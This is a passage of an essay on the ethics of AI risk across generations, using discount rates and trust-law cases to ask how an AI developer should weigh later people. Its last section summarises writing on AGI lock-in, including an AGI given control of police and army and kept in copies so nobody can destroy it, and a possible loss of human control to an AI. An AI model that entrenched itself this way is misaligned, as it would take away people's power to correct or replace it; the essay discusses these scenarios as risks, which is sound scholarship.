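Most people think that parents may do more for their own children than for strangers. A generation has closer ties to its children than to people who will be born in 2500, so perhaps it may give its children more weight. According to Mogensen, Stern called this the "only ethical argument for positive δ that has some traction", where δ is the rate at which people's welfare is discounted just because it comes later. Mogensen finds that moral philosophers have given the argument surprisingly little attention. He suggests that they may agree on a rate of zero because they have neglected reasons that depend on who is acting.

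Parfit objected that family ties do not weaken at a steady rate for ever. People born in 2500 and 3000 are equally strangers to us, but a pure time preference of 1 per cent a year gives the later group less than a hundredth of the earlier group's weight. He also argued that special ties give us no reason to discount grave harms. A father may pay for his daughter's education and not for a stranger's, but he may not expose the stranger to a deadly risk so that his daughter can go to a better school.

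A steward has even less excuse to favour people because of special ties. A trustee may not favour the widow out of fondness, and OpenAI's nonprofit has duties to "all of humanity". An elected government might owe its own citizens something extra, but that would not entitle it to endanger everyone else.

### Would equal weight demand too much?

If all later people count equally and there may be a great many of them, the living might have to give up almost everything for them. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed this with a simple model in which savings earn a constant return for ever and are the only source of growth. Without pure time preference, people should save 1/η of their income, which is two-thirds if η is 1.5.

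Nordhaus imagined a flaw in the climate that would reduce consumption by 0.1 per cent every year, starting in about 200 years and continuing for ever. On Stern's figures, people today should give up 56 per cent of a year's consumption to prevent it. With a pure time preference of 1.5 per cent, they should give up only about 0.3 per cent.

These results are a good reason to doubt that any generation must do whatever would produce the most welfare over all time. But Cowen and Parfit replied that we can limit how much a generation must sacrifice without giving later people less weight. Suppose preventing a disaster 100 years from now would require the same sacrifice as preventing an equally bad one 200 years from now. A pure time preference of 1 per cent a year would still make the earlier disaster count 2.7 times as much.

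Discounting is also a clumsy way to limit how much present people must sacrifice. In Arrow's model with a 5 per cent return, a pure time preference of 1 per cent would reduce saving only from 67 to 53 per cent of income. Reducing it to 25 per cent would require a rate of about 3.1 per cent, and people living a century later would then count for less than 5 per cent as much as we do. In models where technology also improves without extra saving, present people need to sacrifice less even without discounting, because later people will be rich anyway.

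Trust law directly limits how much the widow must sacrifice by giving her a right to a reasonable income, without making the grandchildren lesser beneficiaries. Patients who might die during a delay in releasing AI could make a similar claim. They would lose years of life, so their objection is much stronger than that of someone asked to save more. Their claim depends on what they would lose, so they don't need to argue that later people matter less.

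### Endless time

Some economists defend pure time preference for a mathematical reason. If humanity might last for ever, total welfare could be infinite, and it becomes hard to say which of two futures is better. Suppose that each generation has a welfare of 1 or 0, and compare these two endless futures:

A: 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …

B: 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …

B is better for the second generation and the same for everyone else, so it seems clearly better. But both futures contain endless 1s and endless 0s, so we could turn A into B just by rearranging the generations. If it doesn't matter who comes when, the two should be equally good. Equal treatment therefore conflicts with efficiency, the principle that a future is better if it is better for someone and worse for no one.

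Tjalling Koopmans showed in 1960 that any numerical ranking of endless futures must favour earlier welfare if it meets a few reasonable-looking conditions. Later economists tried a weaker kind of equal treatment, which requires only that rearranging a finite number of generations leaves the ranking unchanged. Peter Diamond found in 1965 that this still conflicts with efficiency if small changes in welfare must not cause sudden jumps in the ranking. In 2003, Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved that no numerical score can satisfy both equal treatment and efficiency, even if sudden jumps are allowed. Rankings without scores can satisfy both, but William Zame and Luc Lauwers later showed that nobody can write down an explicit one that compares every pair of futures.

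If humanity will certainly end at some point, we can add up everyone's welfare with equal weights. A constant extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year also avoids the problem, because humanity can then expect about 1,000 more years. But the problem may return if the yearly risk keeps falling towards zero, as it must for humanity to have a real chance of lasting for ever.

Even then, we could stop requiring a ranking of every pair of futures. For example, we could call one future better if its running total of welfare eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. Under this rule, B is better than A, but two futures go unranked if the lead keeps changing forever. A steward can probably accept some unranked pairs.

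The mathematics also does not support any particular rate. A pure time preference of 0.0001 per cent a year would make the totals finite as long as welfare in each year has a fixed upper limit, and people living 500 years from now would still count for 99.95 per cent as much as we do. So none of the arguments for pure time preference gives a steward a good reason to treat later lives as less important, and doing so would violate impartiality.

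### When later people are richer

Impartiality requires a steward to apply some growth discounting when comparing extra consumption for richer and poorer people. If £100 does a poor person twenty times as much good as it does a rich person, counting the two sums equally would give the rich person's welfare more weight. How much further a steward should go to reduce inequality is a matter of judgement.

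The same reasoning must apply between people alive today. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for the British Treasury, recommend an η of 1.25 both for comparing generations and for comparing rich and poor people today. At that value, an extra pound counts about 2.4 times as much for someone with half the income, and about 100 times as much for someone with a fortieth. A steward who gave later people's money less weight because they would be rich, but sold AI mainly to people who are rich now, would be applying the principle selectively.

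Growth discounting applies to extra consumption but not to survival, because richer people have more to lose in a catastrophe. In the earlier example, where welfare was 6 + ln(c), a year of life for people 7.2 times as rich as us would contain about 8 units of welfare, compared with 6 for ours. Discounting their lives by 95 per cent because they were rich would therefore be a serious mistake.

British officials have made a similar distinction for health. The Green Book, the Treasury's manual for judging public spending, discounted most benefits at 3.5 per cent a year but health at only 1.5 per cent, because it did not assume that health matters less to richer people. Freeman and Groom want to put a money value on health, let that value rise over time and then discount it at the normal rate. This makes little difference. A health benefit that would be worth £100,000 today has a present value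 of £47,500 if it comes in 50 years and is discounted at 1.5 per cent. If its value instead rises by 2 per cent a year and is discounted at 3.5 per cent, its present value is £48,200.

If AI leaves later people worse off, growth discounting makes an extra pound count for more later than it does now. Suppose consumption per person falls by 1 per cent a year. With an η of 1.5 and no pure time preference, the discount rate is minus 1.5 per cent, and an extra £100 in a century counts for about as much as £450 today.

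Even a small chance that later people will be poorer than we are can greatly increase the weight we should give to their money. If they will certainly be 7.2 times as rich as we are, an extra pound for them counts for about 5 per cent as much as an extra pound for us. If there is a 10 per cent chance that they will instead be half as rich as we are, the figure rises to about 33 per cent, because an extra pound would be worth so much more to them if they were poor. A steward who discounts the costs of AI going wrong by assuming that AI will make everyone rich is ignoring the cases that matter most.

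Average growth can mislead too. AI might raise average consumption sharply while most people gained nothing. An extra pound would then be worth as much to most people as it is now. Freeman and Groom advise the Treasury to consider carefully whether to use mean or median consumption. For AI, that choice could determine whether there is any reason to discount.

### Doubts about the future

A steward should give less weight to an uncertain benefit. Impartiality requires this, because otherwise a one-in-ten chance of helping later people would count as much as certain help for people alive now. But Parfit objected to using a yearly discount rate to account for uncertainty, because later events are not always less certain. Scientists can be almost sure that some nuclear waste will still be dangerous in 500 years, even when nobody knows who will win next year's election.

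The old Green Book discount rate included 1 percentage point for catastrophic risk. This covered threats to humanity's existence, individual deaths and projects becoming obsolete, without specifying how much was for each. If the whole amount were a yearly risk of extinction, humanity would probably not survive a century. Freeman and Groom recommend treating these dangers separately, and a steward needs to do so too. Above all, if a steward's own decision puts people in danger, it must not use that danger as a reason to care less about them.

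Uncertainty about the discount rate itself usually gives the distant future more weight. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that we should average the weights that different rates produce, not the rates. Suppose there is an even chance that the right rate is 1 per cent or 7 per cent. A benefit in 100 years then has a weight of

½ × (1/1.01^100 + 1/1.07^100) = ½ × (0.370 + 0.001) = 0.185

A single rate of about 1.7 per cent would give the same result. The average rate, 4 per cent, would give a weight of only 0.02. The effective rate falls from 3.5 per cent over 10 years to 1.1 per cent over 500 years, because the 7 per cent case soon contributes almost nothing to the average weight.

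Christian Gollier, another economist, found a puzzle here. If we instead average what £1 invested today would grow to after 100 years, we get £435, which implies an effective rate of 6.3 per cent. Gollier and Weitzman largely settled the puzzle in 2010. An extra pound is worth more in futures where growth has been poor, and once we allow for that, the long-term rate does fall towards its lowest possible value. So a steward would be wrong to apply a middling rate for centuries just because experts disagree.

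### What the money could earn

Suppose a project will cause £1 million of damage in 100 years. If money earns 3 per cent a year after inflation, £52,000 invested today would pay for the damage. An impartial steward can count the cost as £52,000 if someone invests that money and it reaches the people who suffer the damage. If the steward uses the £52,000 figure but spends the money on something else, later people lose the full £1 million.

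Parfit pointed out that this reasoning fails for benefits that nobody can reinvest, such as health or a clean environment. It also fails for extinction, because no fund could make up for the loss, however much wealth AI had produced.

Trust law discounts future money in the same limited way. Suppose the widow will live exactly 20 more years, and she and the grandchildren agree to divide the £1 million fund now. At an interest rate of 4 per cent, the grandchildren's right to £1 million in 20 years is worth about £456,000 today, and the widow's income until then is worth the other £544,000. The grandchildren lose nothing, because £456,000 invested at 4 per cent will grow to £1 million by the time they would have inherited. The *Chesterfield* formula used the same arithmetic.

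The low present value doesn't reduce what the trustee owes the grandchildren. In the Hemsley case, a buyer would have paid very little for the great-grandchildren's uncertain interest, but the court still made sure someone spoke for them. A steward can likewise discount what later people would receive and still give those people equal consideration.

### British and American rates in 2026

Britain now gives later benefits more weight than it did. The Green Book's old discount rate of 3.5 per cent combined 0.5 per cent for pure time preference, 2 per cent for growth (with an η of 1) and the extra 1 per cent for catastrophic risk. According to HM Treasury, the rate was lower for later years, at 3 per cent for years 31 to 75 and then 2.5 per cent. In September 2026 the Treasury announced a cut in the main rate to 3 per cent, as Parashuraman reported for Reuters. The government confirmed the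 cut in its October budget, and ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part (University of York (2026)).

Freeman and Groom started from the Ramsey formula, with a pure time preference of 0.5 per cent, growth of 1.5 per cent and an η of 1.25. They subtracted 0.5 percentage points for the chance of rare economic disasters, which gave 1.875 per cent. They rounded this to 2 per cent, partly because inflation-protected government bonds were paying about the same, and added 1 percentage point because most projects pay less when the economy does badly. They wanted the resulting 3 per cent rate to fall to 2.5 per cent after 30 years and 2.25 per cent after 75.

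They also recommended a much lower rate, starting at 1.5 per cent, for projects that help most when society is in serious trouble, such as preparing for pandemics. Work to protect people from an AI disaster that would leave the survivors much poorer seems to belong in that category.

The United States has moved in the opposite direction. In 2023 it adopted a single discount rate of 2 per cent for judging regulations, but it rescinded that guidance in January 2025 (Cordes, 2026). EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* explains that officials went back to rules from 2003, which use 3 per cent for effects on consumption and 7 per cent for effects on investment. The 2003 rules also allow an extra calculation at a lower rate when a regulation has important effects on later generations.

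In 2025, the White House budget director reinstated 1992 guidance that sets a standard discount rate of 7 per cent after inflation for public investment (Vought (2025), in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*). The budget office also publishes rates each year for narrower choices, such as whether an agency should lease or buy a building. The 2026 rates run from 3.4 to 4.1 per cent before inflation, and they do not apply to regulations or to the costs and benefits of public investment (OMB (2026), in *Discount Rates for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Federal Programs*).

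The table below shows how much these rates matter over a century.

| Rate or schedule | Present value of 100 received in 100 years |
|---|---|
| Stern, 1.4% | 25 |
| Nordhaus, 5.5% | 0.5 |
| Green Book before October 2026, 3.5% falling to 2.5% | 5.1 |
| Freeman and Groom, most projects, 3% falling to 2.25% | 7.8 |
| Freeman and Groom, protection against disasters, 1.5% falling to 0.75% | 34 |
| American regulations under the 2023 rules, 2% | 14 |
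| American regulations under the 2003 rules, 3% | 5.2 |
| American regulations under the 2003 rules, 7% | 0.1 |

A steward should be wary of borrowing any of these rates, because they combine reasons for discounting that apply to money with reasons that would apply to lives. The British rate includes a pure time preference of 0.5 per cent, which alone would reduce the weight given to people living a century from now to 61 per cent. Freeman and Groom kept it based on expert opinion and the best available evidence, though they acknowledged that good evidence about social preferences was scarce. Such a discount may do little harm when officials are choosing between two roads, but it would matter a great deal when they are assessing a risk to everyone who will ever live.

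Freeman and Groom do not recommend standard discounting for such a risk either. For effects more than 125 years away, they want officials to analyse welfare directly. For extinction or decisions that lock society in, they prefer methods that put a value on keeping a choice open. They also want projects that affect several generations to publish their costs and benefits for each period before discounting, so that people can debate fairness separately. A steward could do this before a major release by publishing how many lives it expects the system to save or endanger in each decade, counting every life equally.

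## Can people alive now agree to the risk on everyone's behalf?

People alive now can accept a risk from AI for themselves, but not for people who come later. In trust law, a beneficiary who agrees to a breach of trust gives up only her own right to complain. A court can agree on behalf of people not yet born, but normally only to a change that benefits them. A steward with the support of every living person would therefore still have to justify the risk to those who come later.

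### What one person's consent does

Section 1009 of the Uniform Trust Code, which the Maine Legislature enacted as *Beneficiary's consent, release or ratification*, protects a trustee from a claim by a beneficiary who agreed to the breach of trust, before or after it happened. The protection fails if the trustee's improper conduct led the beneficiary to agree, or if the beneficiary did not know their rights or the important facts. The West Virginia Legislature's section of the same name also requires the beneficiary to have had the capacity to agree.

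Suppose a trustee holds £900,000 for three adult grandchildren in equal shares, and breaches the trust by putting £300,000 into a speculative mine. Two of them knew the risk and agreed to it, but nobody asked the third. If the mine fails, each grandchild loses £100,000, but only the third can make the trustee repay her.

Under the Uniform Trust Code, a parent may agree to something on behalf of an unborn child, but only if their interests don't conflict. For example, a mother who would receive more income from a risky investment could not approve it for children who would inherit whatever was left. Living people who hope that AI will cure them have the same kind of conflict with people who come later.

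### When everyone agrees

Richard Wright left £2,000 of East India Company stock to build up until his great-nephew, Daniel Vautier, was 25. Vautier turned 21, then the age of majority, in March 1841. He was about to marry and asked for the stock immediately. In *Saunders v Vautier*, the Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, held that Vautier did not have to wait, because the stock was already his alone. The rule also lets a group of beneficiaries end a trust, whatever the person who set it up wanted, if all the beneficiaries are capable adults and together own the whole fund.

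A widow and her grandchildren could use this rule to divide their fund today. But if the will also benefits any grandchild born before the widow dies, they can't divide it while another grandchild might still be born. Humanity could never use the rule, because there may always be someone still to be born.

American courts are stricter. In *Claflin v. Claflin* (1889), a father had left his son Adelbert $10,000 at 21, another $10,000 at 25 and the rest at 30. Nobody else had an interest in the money, and Adelbert asked for all of it before he was 25. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court refused. It reasoned that the father was entitled to set conditions on his gift, and that the delay had a purpose because Adelbert was less likely to waste money he did not yet have.

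*Claflin* is less relevant to AI in general, because humanity has no settlor whose plan a court could protect. It is more relevant to OpenAI's nonprofit, which has a stated mission and a public official to enforce it. Even if every ChatGPT user voted for faster releases, the nonprofit's directors would still have to follow that mission.

### How courts agree for the unborn

English judges used to approve changes to trusts on behalf of children and people not yet born, often in private hearings. The House of Lords ended this practice in *Chapman v Chapman* (1954). Sir Robert Chapman and his wife had set up trusts for their grandchildren, and the trustees and adult beneficiaries wanted to rearrange them to avoid a tax on death. Lord Simonds, the Lord Chancellor, held that a court's job was to carry out a trust. It could settle a genuine dispute on a child's behalf or approve an unauthorised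 step to rescue the property, but it could not rewrite the trust just because a child would be better off. He left any reform to Parliament. Lord Oaksey agreed only with great hesitation, because adults could cancel a trust and write a new one, while a court could not do this for children even when their interests seemed to demand it.

Parliament responded with the *Variation of Trusts Act 1958*. When Lord Conesford introduced the bill in the House of Lords, he said the court would approve changes that the absent beneficiaries would accept if they were well advised and able to answer. The Act lets the High Court agree to changes on behalf of children, the unborn and some people whom nobody can yet identify. Except under one special kind of trust, the change must benefit each person for whom the court agrees. The Act does not let the court agree for a capable adult who refuses.

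Judges consider more than money when they assess benefit. In *Re Weston's Settlement Trusts* (1968), the Court of Appeal refused to approve a scheme that would have uprooted children from England to save tax. Lord Denning said that the court's function was "to protect those who cannot protect themselves". A proposal must also bring a real benefit, not just avoid harm, according to principles from a later case reported in the Solicitors Journal.

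Under *Re Cohen's Will Trusts* (1959), a court should still be willing to take a risk for a child that an adult would take for herself. Suppose an unborn grandchild would receive £600,000 after tax from the existing trust. A new arrangement would give her £900,000, but with a 2 per cent chance of failing and leaving her £500,000. Most adults would accept that risk, so a judge could accept it for her. The principles in the Solicitors Journal limit this to minor risks, which excludes a 2 per cent chance of extinction.

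In *Swan & Ors v Gibbs & Ors* (2020), the High Court considered the interests of a child who would almost certainly never exist. James Cayzer-Colvin, aged 55, had two adult daughters, and the family wanted to extend its trusts for 125 years. Any further child born before the elder daughter turned 25, about five months after the hearing, would lose the chance to own a share of one fund outright and have an income for life instead. The judge said he had to assume that such a child would be born, however unlikely. He was satisfied that the child would benefit overall, partly because the daughters wanted the same change to their own rights.

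That reasoning partly supports a steward who points out that living people would share the danger from AI. A risk that people accept for themselves may be reasonable to accept for others. But the daughters were young and were giving up the same thing the future child would, whereas a dying voter has much less to lose from a failed launch than someone born later.

### The Prince trust

The Rhode Island Superior Court case *Wood Prince v. Lynch* (2008) concerned an agreement to end a trust early. Frederick Henry Prince had created the trust in 1932 to hold his company, which owned the Chicago stockyards. The stockyards closed in 1971, and the trust was due to end in January 2019. It had 33 living beneficiaries, 16 of them children, and the family had been quarrelling over it since 1959. In June 2007, the trustees and all the adult beneficiaries signed the agreement to divide the money and stop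 suing each other.

Their signatures were not enough, so the court appointed guardians for the children and for people not yet born. Some guardians thought the agreement gave the people they represented too little protection, and the adults then improved it. They added payments for children who would be old enough to work for the company by 2019, since the trust rewarded relatives who worked there. They also agreed to provide for any children they might have later. The trust would buy an annuity to keep up certain yearly payments until 2019, including to people not yet entitled to them.

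One guardian left it to the judge to decide whether the payments to a girl of eight and a boy of three were large enough. The judge found them fair because the children had little chance of winning their claims in court. Another guardian agreed on behalf of the unborn but not for any unknown living relatives, because she could not tell what would be good for them. The judge ruled that these relatives' consent was unnecessary. A search had found no such people, and the same doubt would have remained if the trust had run until 2019.

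The court approved the agreement in October 2008, on condition that the tax authorities did not withdraw the trust's tax exemption. It found that continued lawsuits were more certain to defeat Prince's purposes than ending the trust early. It also held that circumstances had changed so much that it could have ended the trust even without everyone's consent.

So a court can sometimes do a good job of agreeing for people who don't exist yet. The guardians were useful because they could object and the adults had money to offer. A representative of later people could bargain with a steward in the same way over wealth or how long to test a system. No payment could compensate later people for extinction, so the representative would have to insist on a lower risk of it.

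### Cutting people out

In *Hodges v. Johnson*, the New Hampshire courts undid transfers that had cut the settlor's son and two stepchildren out of the trusts. When the transfers were made, nobody represented the people who stood to lose. In 2010, 2012 and 2013, one of the trustees resigned, the settlor's lawyer, Joseph McDonald, took his place and signed the papers, and the trustee then returned. The last transfer also cut out the settlor's wife.

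The trustees argued that they could remove the son and stepchildren without further thought because these beneficiaries had only a hope of being paid one day. The New Hampshire Supreme Court disagreed, holding that trustees owe the duty of impartiality to every beneficiary, whether their interest is present or future, certain or uncertain. Two trustees also lost their positions. The settlor seems to have wanted the changes, but he had given up the power to make them when he created the trusts. One judge dissented, mainly because neither side had argued impartiality on appeal.

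Unlike the son and stepchildren, people not yet born cannot sue, and even trustees who consider them may leave them with nothing. In the High Court's *SwissIndependent Trustees SA v Robert Sofer & Ors* (2024), a trustee wanted to close a group of family trusts and pay about 7.5 million Australian dollars to the adults, leaving nothing for the children and the unborn. A lawyer for them set out the plan's advantages and disadvantages, and the judge approved it. The children and the unborn had never had a right to any particular sum, the trustee already intended to pay everything to the adults by the end of 2026, and the adults said they would pass their wealth on. The judge gave written reasons for the benefit of those who had lost their chance of a payment.

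This case is consistent with the 1958 Act because the trustee was using a power the trusts already gave it. The judge only had to decide whether a reasonable trustee could use the power in that way. Nobody has given a steward such a power over later people's lives. The judge also took some comfort from the parents' plan to leave money to their children, but extinction would leave no one to inherit.

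### Would a vote for fast AI be enough?

If every adult on Earth voted to launch a superintelligence despite a 5 per cent risk of extinction, they could hardly complain about the risk afterwards, but the steward would still be accountable to more than two billion children and to people born after the vote. If one adult in ten voted against, the steward would be accountable to them too, because in trust law a majority cannot waive a minority's right to complain.

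Even the voters' consent would count only if they knew the important facts. A company that advertised possible cures but hid poor results from its safety tests would not have valid consent. Nobody knows the true risk, but that alone need not make consent impossible. Patients agree to experimental surgery when their doctors admit that the odds are uncertain. The steward would also have to admit the uncertainty and disclose the less favourable estimates.

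Living people have not agreed either. A poll published in October 2026 by AP-NORC, an American research centre, found that most adults thought AI was developing too fast. This doesn't show what risk of catastrophe they would accept in exchange for a cure for cancer, and some may have been thinking about their jobs. But the finding makes it very hard for a steward to claim that the public has consented to the present pace. Widespread use of AI doesn't show consent, since someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe has not agreed to whatever its developer builds next.

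### Laws, delays and risks that help later people

Legislatures routinely bind later people without their consent. They borrow money that people not yet born will repay, and they approve nuclear power stations whose waste will outlast the state. So consent cannot be the only source of legitimacy, and an elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how much risk its citizens should run. But extinction is irreversible, unlike most laws, which a later parliament can repeal. One country's voters also have no authority over the rest of the world. When Parliament gave judges power to make decisions for the unborn in 1958, it required those decisions to benefit them.

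Later people have not agreed to a delay either, nor have today's patients. If every choice required everyone's consent, a steward could neither release an AI system nor hold it back. Family trusts mostly avoid this problem because the settlor's terms apply until someone validly changes them. Humanity has no such terms, so a steward can't treat delay as a default that needs no defence.

Lord Conesford's test is more helpful here because it depends on what absent people would accept with good advice. Whether people who would never exist have any complaint is a separate question, but a representative can at least assume, as the judge did in *Swan*, that later people will be born. Suppose other dangers carry a 5 per cent risk of extinction over the next century, and launching a superintelligence now would add a 1 per cent risk but reduce the risk from those dangers to 2 per cent. The chance of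 survival would rise from 95 to about 97 per cent, so someone speaking for later people should prefer the launch to a permanent ban.

But the representative should also ask about a later launch, as the guardians in the Prince case asked for better terms. Suppose that ten more years of research would cut the launch risk to 0.2 per cent, while other dangers added a 0.5 per cent risk in the meantime. The chance of survival would then be about 97.3 per cent, slightly better than with an immediate launch, so later people would have good reason to prefer waiting. At today's death rate, about 620 million people would die during those ten years, some of whom the system might have saved. Neither the patients nor later people can consent on the other's behalf, whether to these deaths or to extinction, so the steward has to judge which group has the stronger complaint.

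## How far ahead may one generation bind the next?

Since the seventeenth century, English law has limited how long owners can control who gets their property after they die. The limit in England is now 125 years, while many American states let family trusts last for ever. Decisions about AI raise the same problem on a larger scale. A hasty release could leave later people under rulers or values they can never change, and a permanent ban would bind people who never chose it. But a limit on controlling later people still allows us to protect them, so a restraint on dangerous AI should not end merely because many years have passed.

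### The rule against perpetuities

The Earl of Arundel's eldest son, Thomas, was mentally disabled and would inherit most of the family's property. The earl gave other property to his second son, Henry, but it would pass to a younger son, Charles, if Henry ever succeeded Thomas. When that happened, Henry refused to give up the property and Charles sued. In the *Duke of Norfolk's Case* (1682), the Lord Chancellor, Lord Nottingham, decided for Charles. He reasoned that an owner could not tie up property indefinitely, but that this transfer was allowed because it had to happen, if at all, within the lifetime of people already alive. Judges took about another 150 years to settle the exact time limit.

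Under the rule against perpetuities, a gift is void unless it is certain from the start to take effect or fail within 21 years after the death of someone alive when the gift was created. An owner could therefore provide for the people he knew and for the next generation until its members grew up.

The Ministry of Justice's notes to the *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009* give an example of a valid gift and one of an invalid gift. In the valid one, a man's will leaves £100,000 to the first of Anna's children to reach 21. Anna is alive and can't have children after her death, so any child of hers who reaches 21 will do so within 21 years of her death.

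If the money went instead to the first of Anna's children to become a doctor, the original rule made the gift void, even if her eldest daughter was in her last year at medical school. There was a remote possibility that Anna would have another baby and then die, along with her older children, and that the baby would qualify as a doctor 28 years later, seven years too late. In 1964, Parliament let courts wait and see what happened before declaring a gift void.

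### Why the law limits the dead

The rule helped keep property usable, because few people will buy land that a stranger might claim in 80 years. It also limited control by the dead, who cannot change their minds when circumstances change. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach (2005), in *Jurisdictional Competition for Trust Funds*, quote the Victorian lawyer Arthur Hobhouse, who trusted owners to provide sensibly for people they knew but said that beyond that "the wisest judgment is constantly baffled by the course of events".

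Trustees can now usually sell any asset and reinvest the money, so the first reason is weaker than it was. Others, including the Law Commission in 1998, have defended the rule as fair between generations. They argue that an owner who wants to be free to decide what happens to his property should leave his heirs the same freedom.

A settlor could answer that his heirs had no right to the property in the first place, so he does them no wrong by attaching conditions. That is a fairly good answer for a family fortune, but a steward of AI can't use it, because humanity's future never belonged to the steward.

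### Thellusson's fortune

Peter Thellusson, an English merchant, found a way to tie up a fortune without breaking the rule. He died in 1797, leaving land that produced about £5,000 a year and other property worth more than £600,000. His trustees had to add the income to the capital until the last of his children, grandchildren and great-grandchildren alive at his death had died. His surviving descendants would then share the money, which people expected to exceed £14 million. At 5 per cent a year, £600,000 alone would grow to that amount in about 65 years.

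In *Thellusson v Woodford*, the courts upheld the will because the money would pass to its final owners as soon as those lives ended. The public was angry that relatives alive at the testator's death would get nothing from the estate. According to the Ministry of Justice, people also feared that so much concentrated wealth could compromise the nation's economic independence or threaten the power of the Crown. Parliament responded by limiting how long trustees could accumulate income. By the late twentieth century, a settlor could choose from six periods, such as his own lifetime or 21 years after his death.

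The UK's *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009* removed these limits for new private trusts, though the 125-year rule still stops them accumulating income for ever. At 4 per cent a year, £1 million would grow to about £135 million over 125 years. Most charitable trusts may accumulate income for only 21 years, in which time £1 million would grow to about £2.3 million.

The fear of concentrated power is the part of this history most relevant to AI. A steward might keep its best systems to itself and use them only to build better ones, promising that later generations would benefit. People alive at the time would go without, as Thellusson's children did, while the steward became steadily harder to control.

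### How American states abandoned the rule

The 2009 Act set a 125-year period for almost every new English trust, replacing lifetimes plus 21 years or a fixed period of up to 80 years. An American model statute from 1986 gives a gift 90 years to take effect, and about half the states had adopted some version of it by 2005.

South Dakota had already gone further. In 1983 it abolished the rule in thirteen words, as Kraning recounts in *Trust the Process*, a history of the state's trust industry. Only three states had done this before 1986, when Congress introduced a tax on wealth that skips a generation. Each donor could exempt a fixed sum, which had reached $1.5 million by 2005. A trust within the exemption could benefit successive generations without estate or gift tax for as long as state law let it last. At 2005's top rate of 47 per cent, a fortune taxed at four successive deaths would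 lose 92 per cent of its value, ignoring growth. By the end of 2004, 20 states allowed perpetual trusts.

Sitkoff and Schanzenbach used trustees' reports to federal banking authorities to compare changes in trust assets in states that abolished the rule with changes in states that kept it. Abolition increased a state's trust assets by about $6 billion on average, or 20 per cent. This implied that roughly $100 billion, about a tenth of all the trust assets in the reports, had moved to the 17 states that had abolished the rule by 2003. According to a later post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, the true figure was probably higher, because the data covered only federally regulated banking institutions.

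Abolishing the rule against perpetuities brought trust business only to states that did not tax the income of trusts from elsewhere. States therefore gained little direct tax revenue from abolition, and Sitkoff and Schanzenbach suggest that local interest groups lobbied for it because they would profit from the extra business. Legislatures hardly debated the merits of the rule. Its abolition is therefore poor evidence that perpetual control is harmless, and better evidence that governments competing for business can remove a limit meant to protect later people. Governments that want to attract AI companies could weaken their safety rules in the same way, without anyone deciding that the rules were wrong.

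### Why charities may last for ever

Charities are largely exempt from the rule. A donor can give land to one charity and provide that it passes to another if the first no longer needs it, even 300 years later. But the rule still applies if the property would pass from a family to a charity.

The exemption is reasonable because a charity must benefit the public, so later people are bound by the arrangement but also gain from it. The High Court also supervises charities, and courts can redirect a charity's money if its original purpose becomes impossible. A permanent body in charge of AI would deserve the same tolerance only if it too served the public and someone outside it could change its purposes.

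### Jefferson and Madison

The 125-year limit stops a landowner from deciding who will own his fields in 2200, but it doesn't entitle him to poison them. It therefore doesn't show that our duties to later people run out after about a century. Control and protection are harder to separate when protecting distant people means restricting everyone in between. A ban on dangerous AI that lasted until 2200 would protect people born that year but also control people living in 2100.

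In September 1789, Thomas Jefferson, then the American minister in Paris, argued in *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* that one generation has no right to bind another, because the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living". A usufruct is a right to use property and take what it yields. From a table of deaths, he calculated that half of the adults alive at any time would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this up to 19 years and concluded that every public debt, law and constitution should expire by then, because most of the people who had agreed to it would be dead.

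Jefferson imagined a French generation that borrowed money from Genoa and spent it on eating and drinking. It would pay no interest for 19 years, and its successors would then pay 12⅝ per cent a year for ever. These terms give the lender a return of about 5 per cent a year, because £100 grows to about £253 in 19 years at that rate, and 5 per cent of £253 is a little over £12.60. The terms could therefore be normal for the lender and still unfair to the people who had to pay.

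Madison replied in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (February 1790) that the living own the earth only in its natural state. They also inherit the improvements the dead made, and owe something in return. A war against an invader may benefit people for generations, so it can be fair to leave them part of the war debt. His test was whether the burdens one generation passes on exceed the benefits.

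Madison has the stronger argument about debts, and his test is useful for AI. Later people who inherit cures and scientific knowledge could fairly inherit some of the costs of producing them. A ban would also pass the test, but only while AI remained dangerous, because later people would then get safety in exchange for what they gave up.

Jefferson's calculation also depends on people dying. If AI cut the yearly death rate to 1 in 1,400, as in Bostrom's model, half of today's adults would still be alive in about 970 years. Under Jefferson's principle, a law could then stay in force for centuries while younger people waited for the generation that passed it to become a minority.

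### How AI could make control permanent

*AGI and Lock-in*, a 2022 paper by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, considers whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, could preserve particular values indefinitely. They call a feature of the world locked in if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before a certain time and much less uncertain afterwards. Society could still change a great deal after lock-in, but within a much narrower range.

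Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, summarises how this might work. A dominant government trains an AGI to understand a constitution and makes enforcing it the AGI's goal. It then gives the AGI control of the police and the army, or designs their machines to obey the constitution. It keeps copies of the AGI in several places so that nobody can destroy them all, and periodically reloads the original to check that the goals of later versions have not drifted. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

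He describes several other routes. Rulers who no longer aged could stay in power, and governments might design new people or AI systems to approve of the regime, which would make surveillance unnecessary. Individuals might alter their own minds so that no evidence could change their religious or political beliefs. If groups settled other star systems and found them easy to defend, the first division of territory might last indefinitely.

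Rulers could make their power permanent in stages. A world government that was fairly sure of staying in power for ten years could use that time to secure another 20, and those 20 to secure 40 more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The decisive moment could therefore come long before anyone had built a system that would last for ever.

One objection is that history has never stopped changing, and many rulers have expected their regimes to last. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. The analogy shows that constant change can end, but not that it will. His argument is stronger where he explains how AI might remove each of the past causes of change, such as deaths, foreign rivals and new inventions. He guesses that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the long-run future could be, mostly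 through changes other than human extinction or AI taking power from humans.

The scheme also requires developers to give an AGI a goal that never drifts, which nobody has shown they can do. If they failed, humans might lose control to an AI with different aims, and that loss could be just as permanent. Both outcomes give a steward reason not to hurry.

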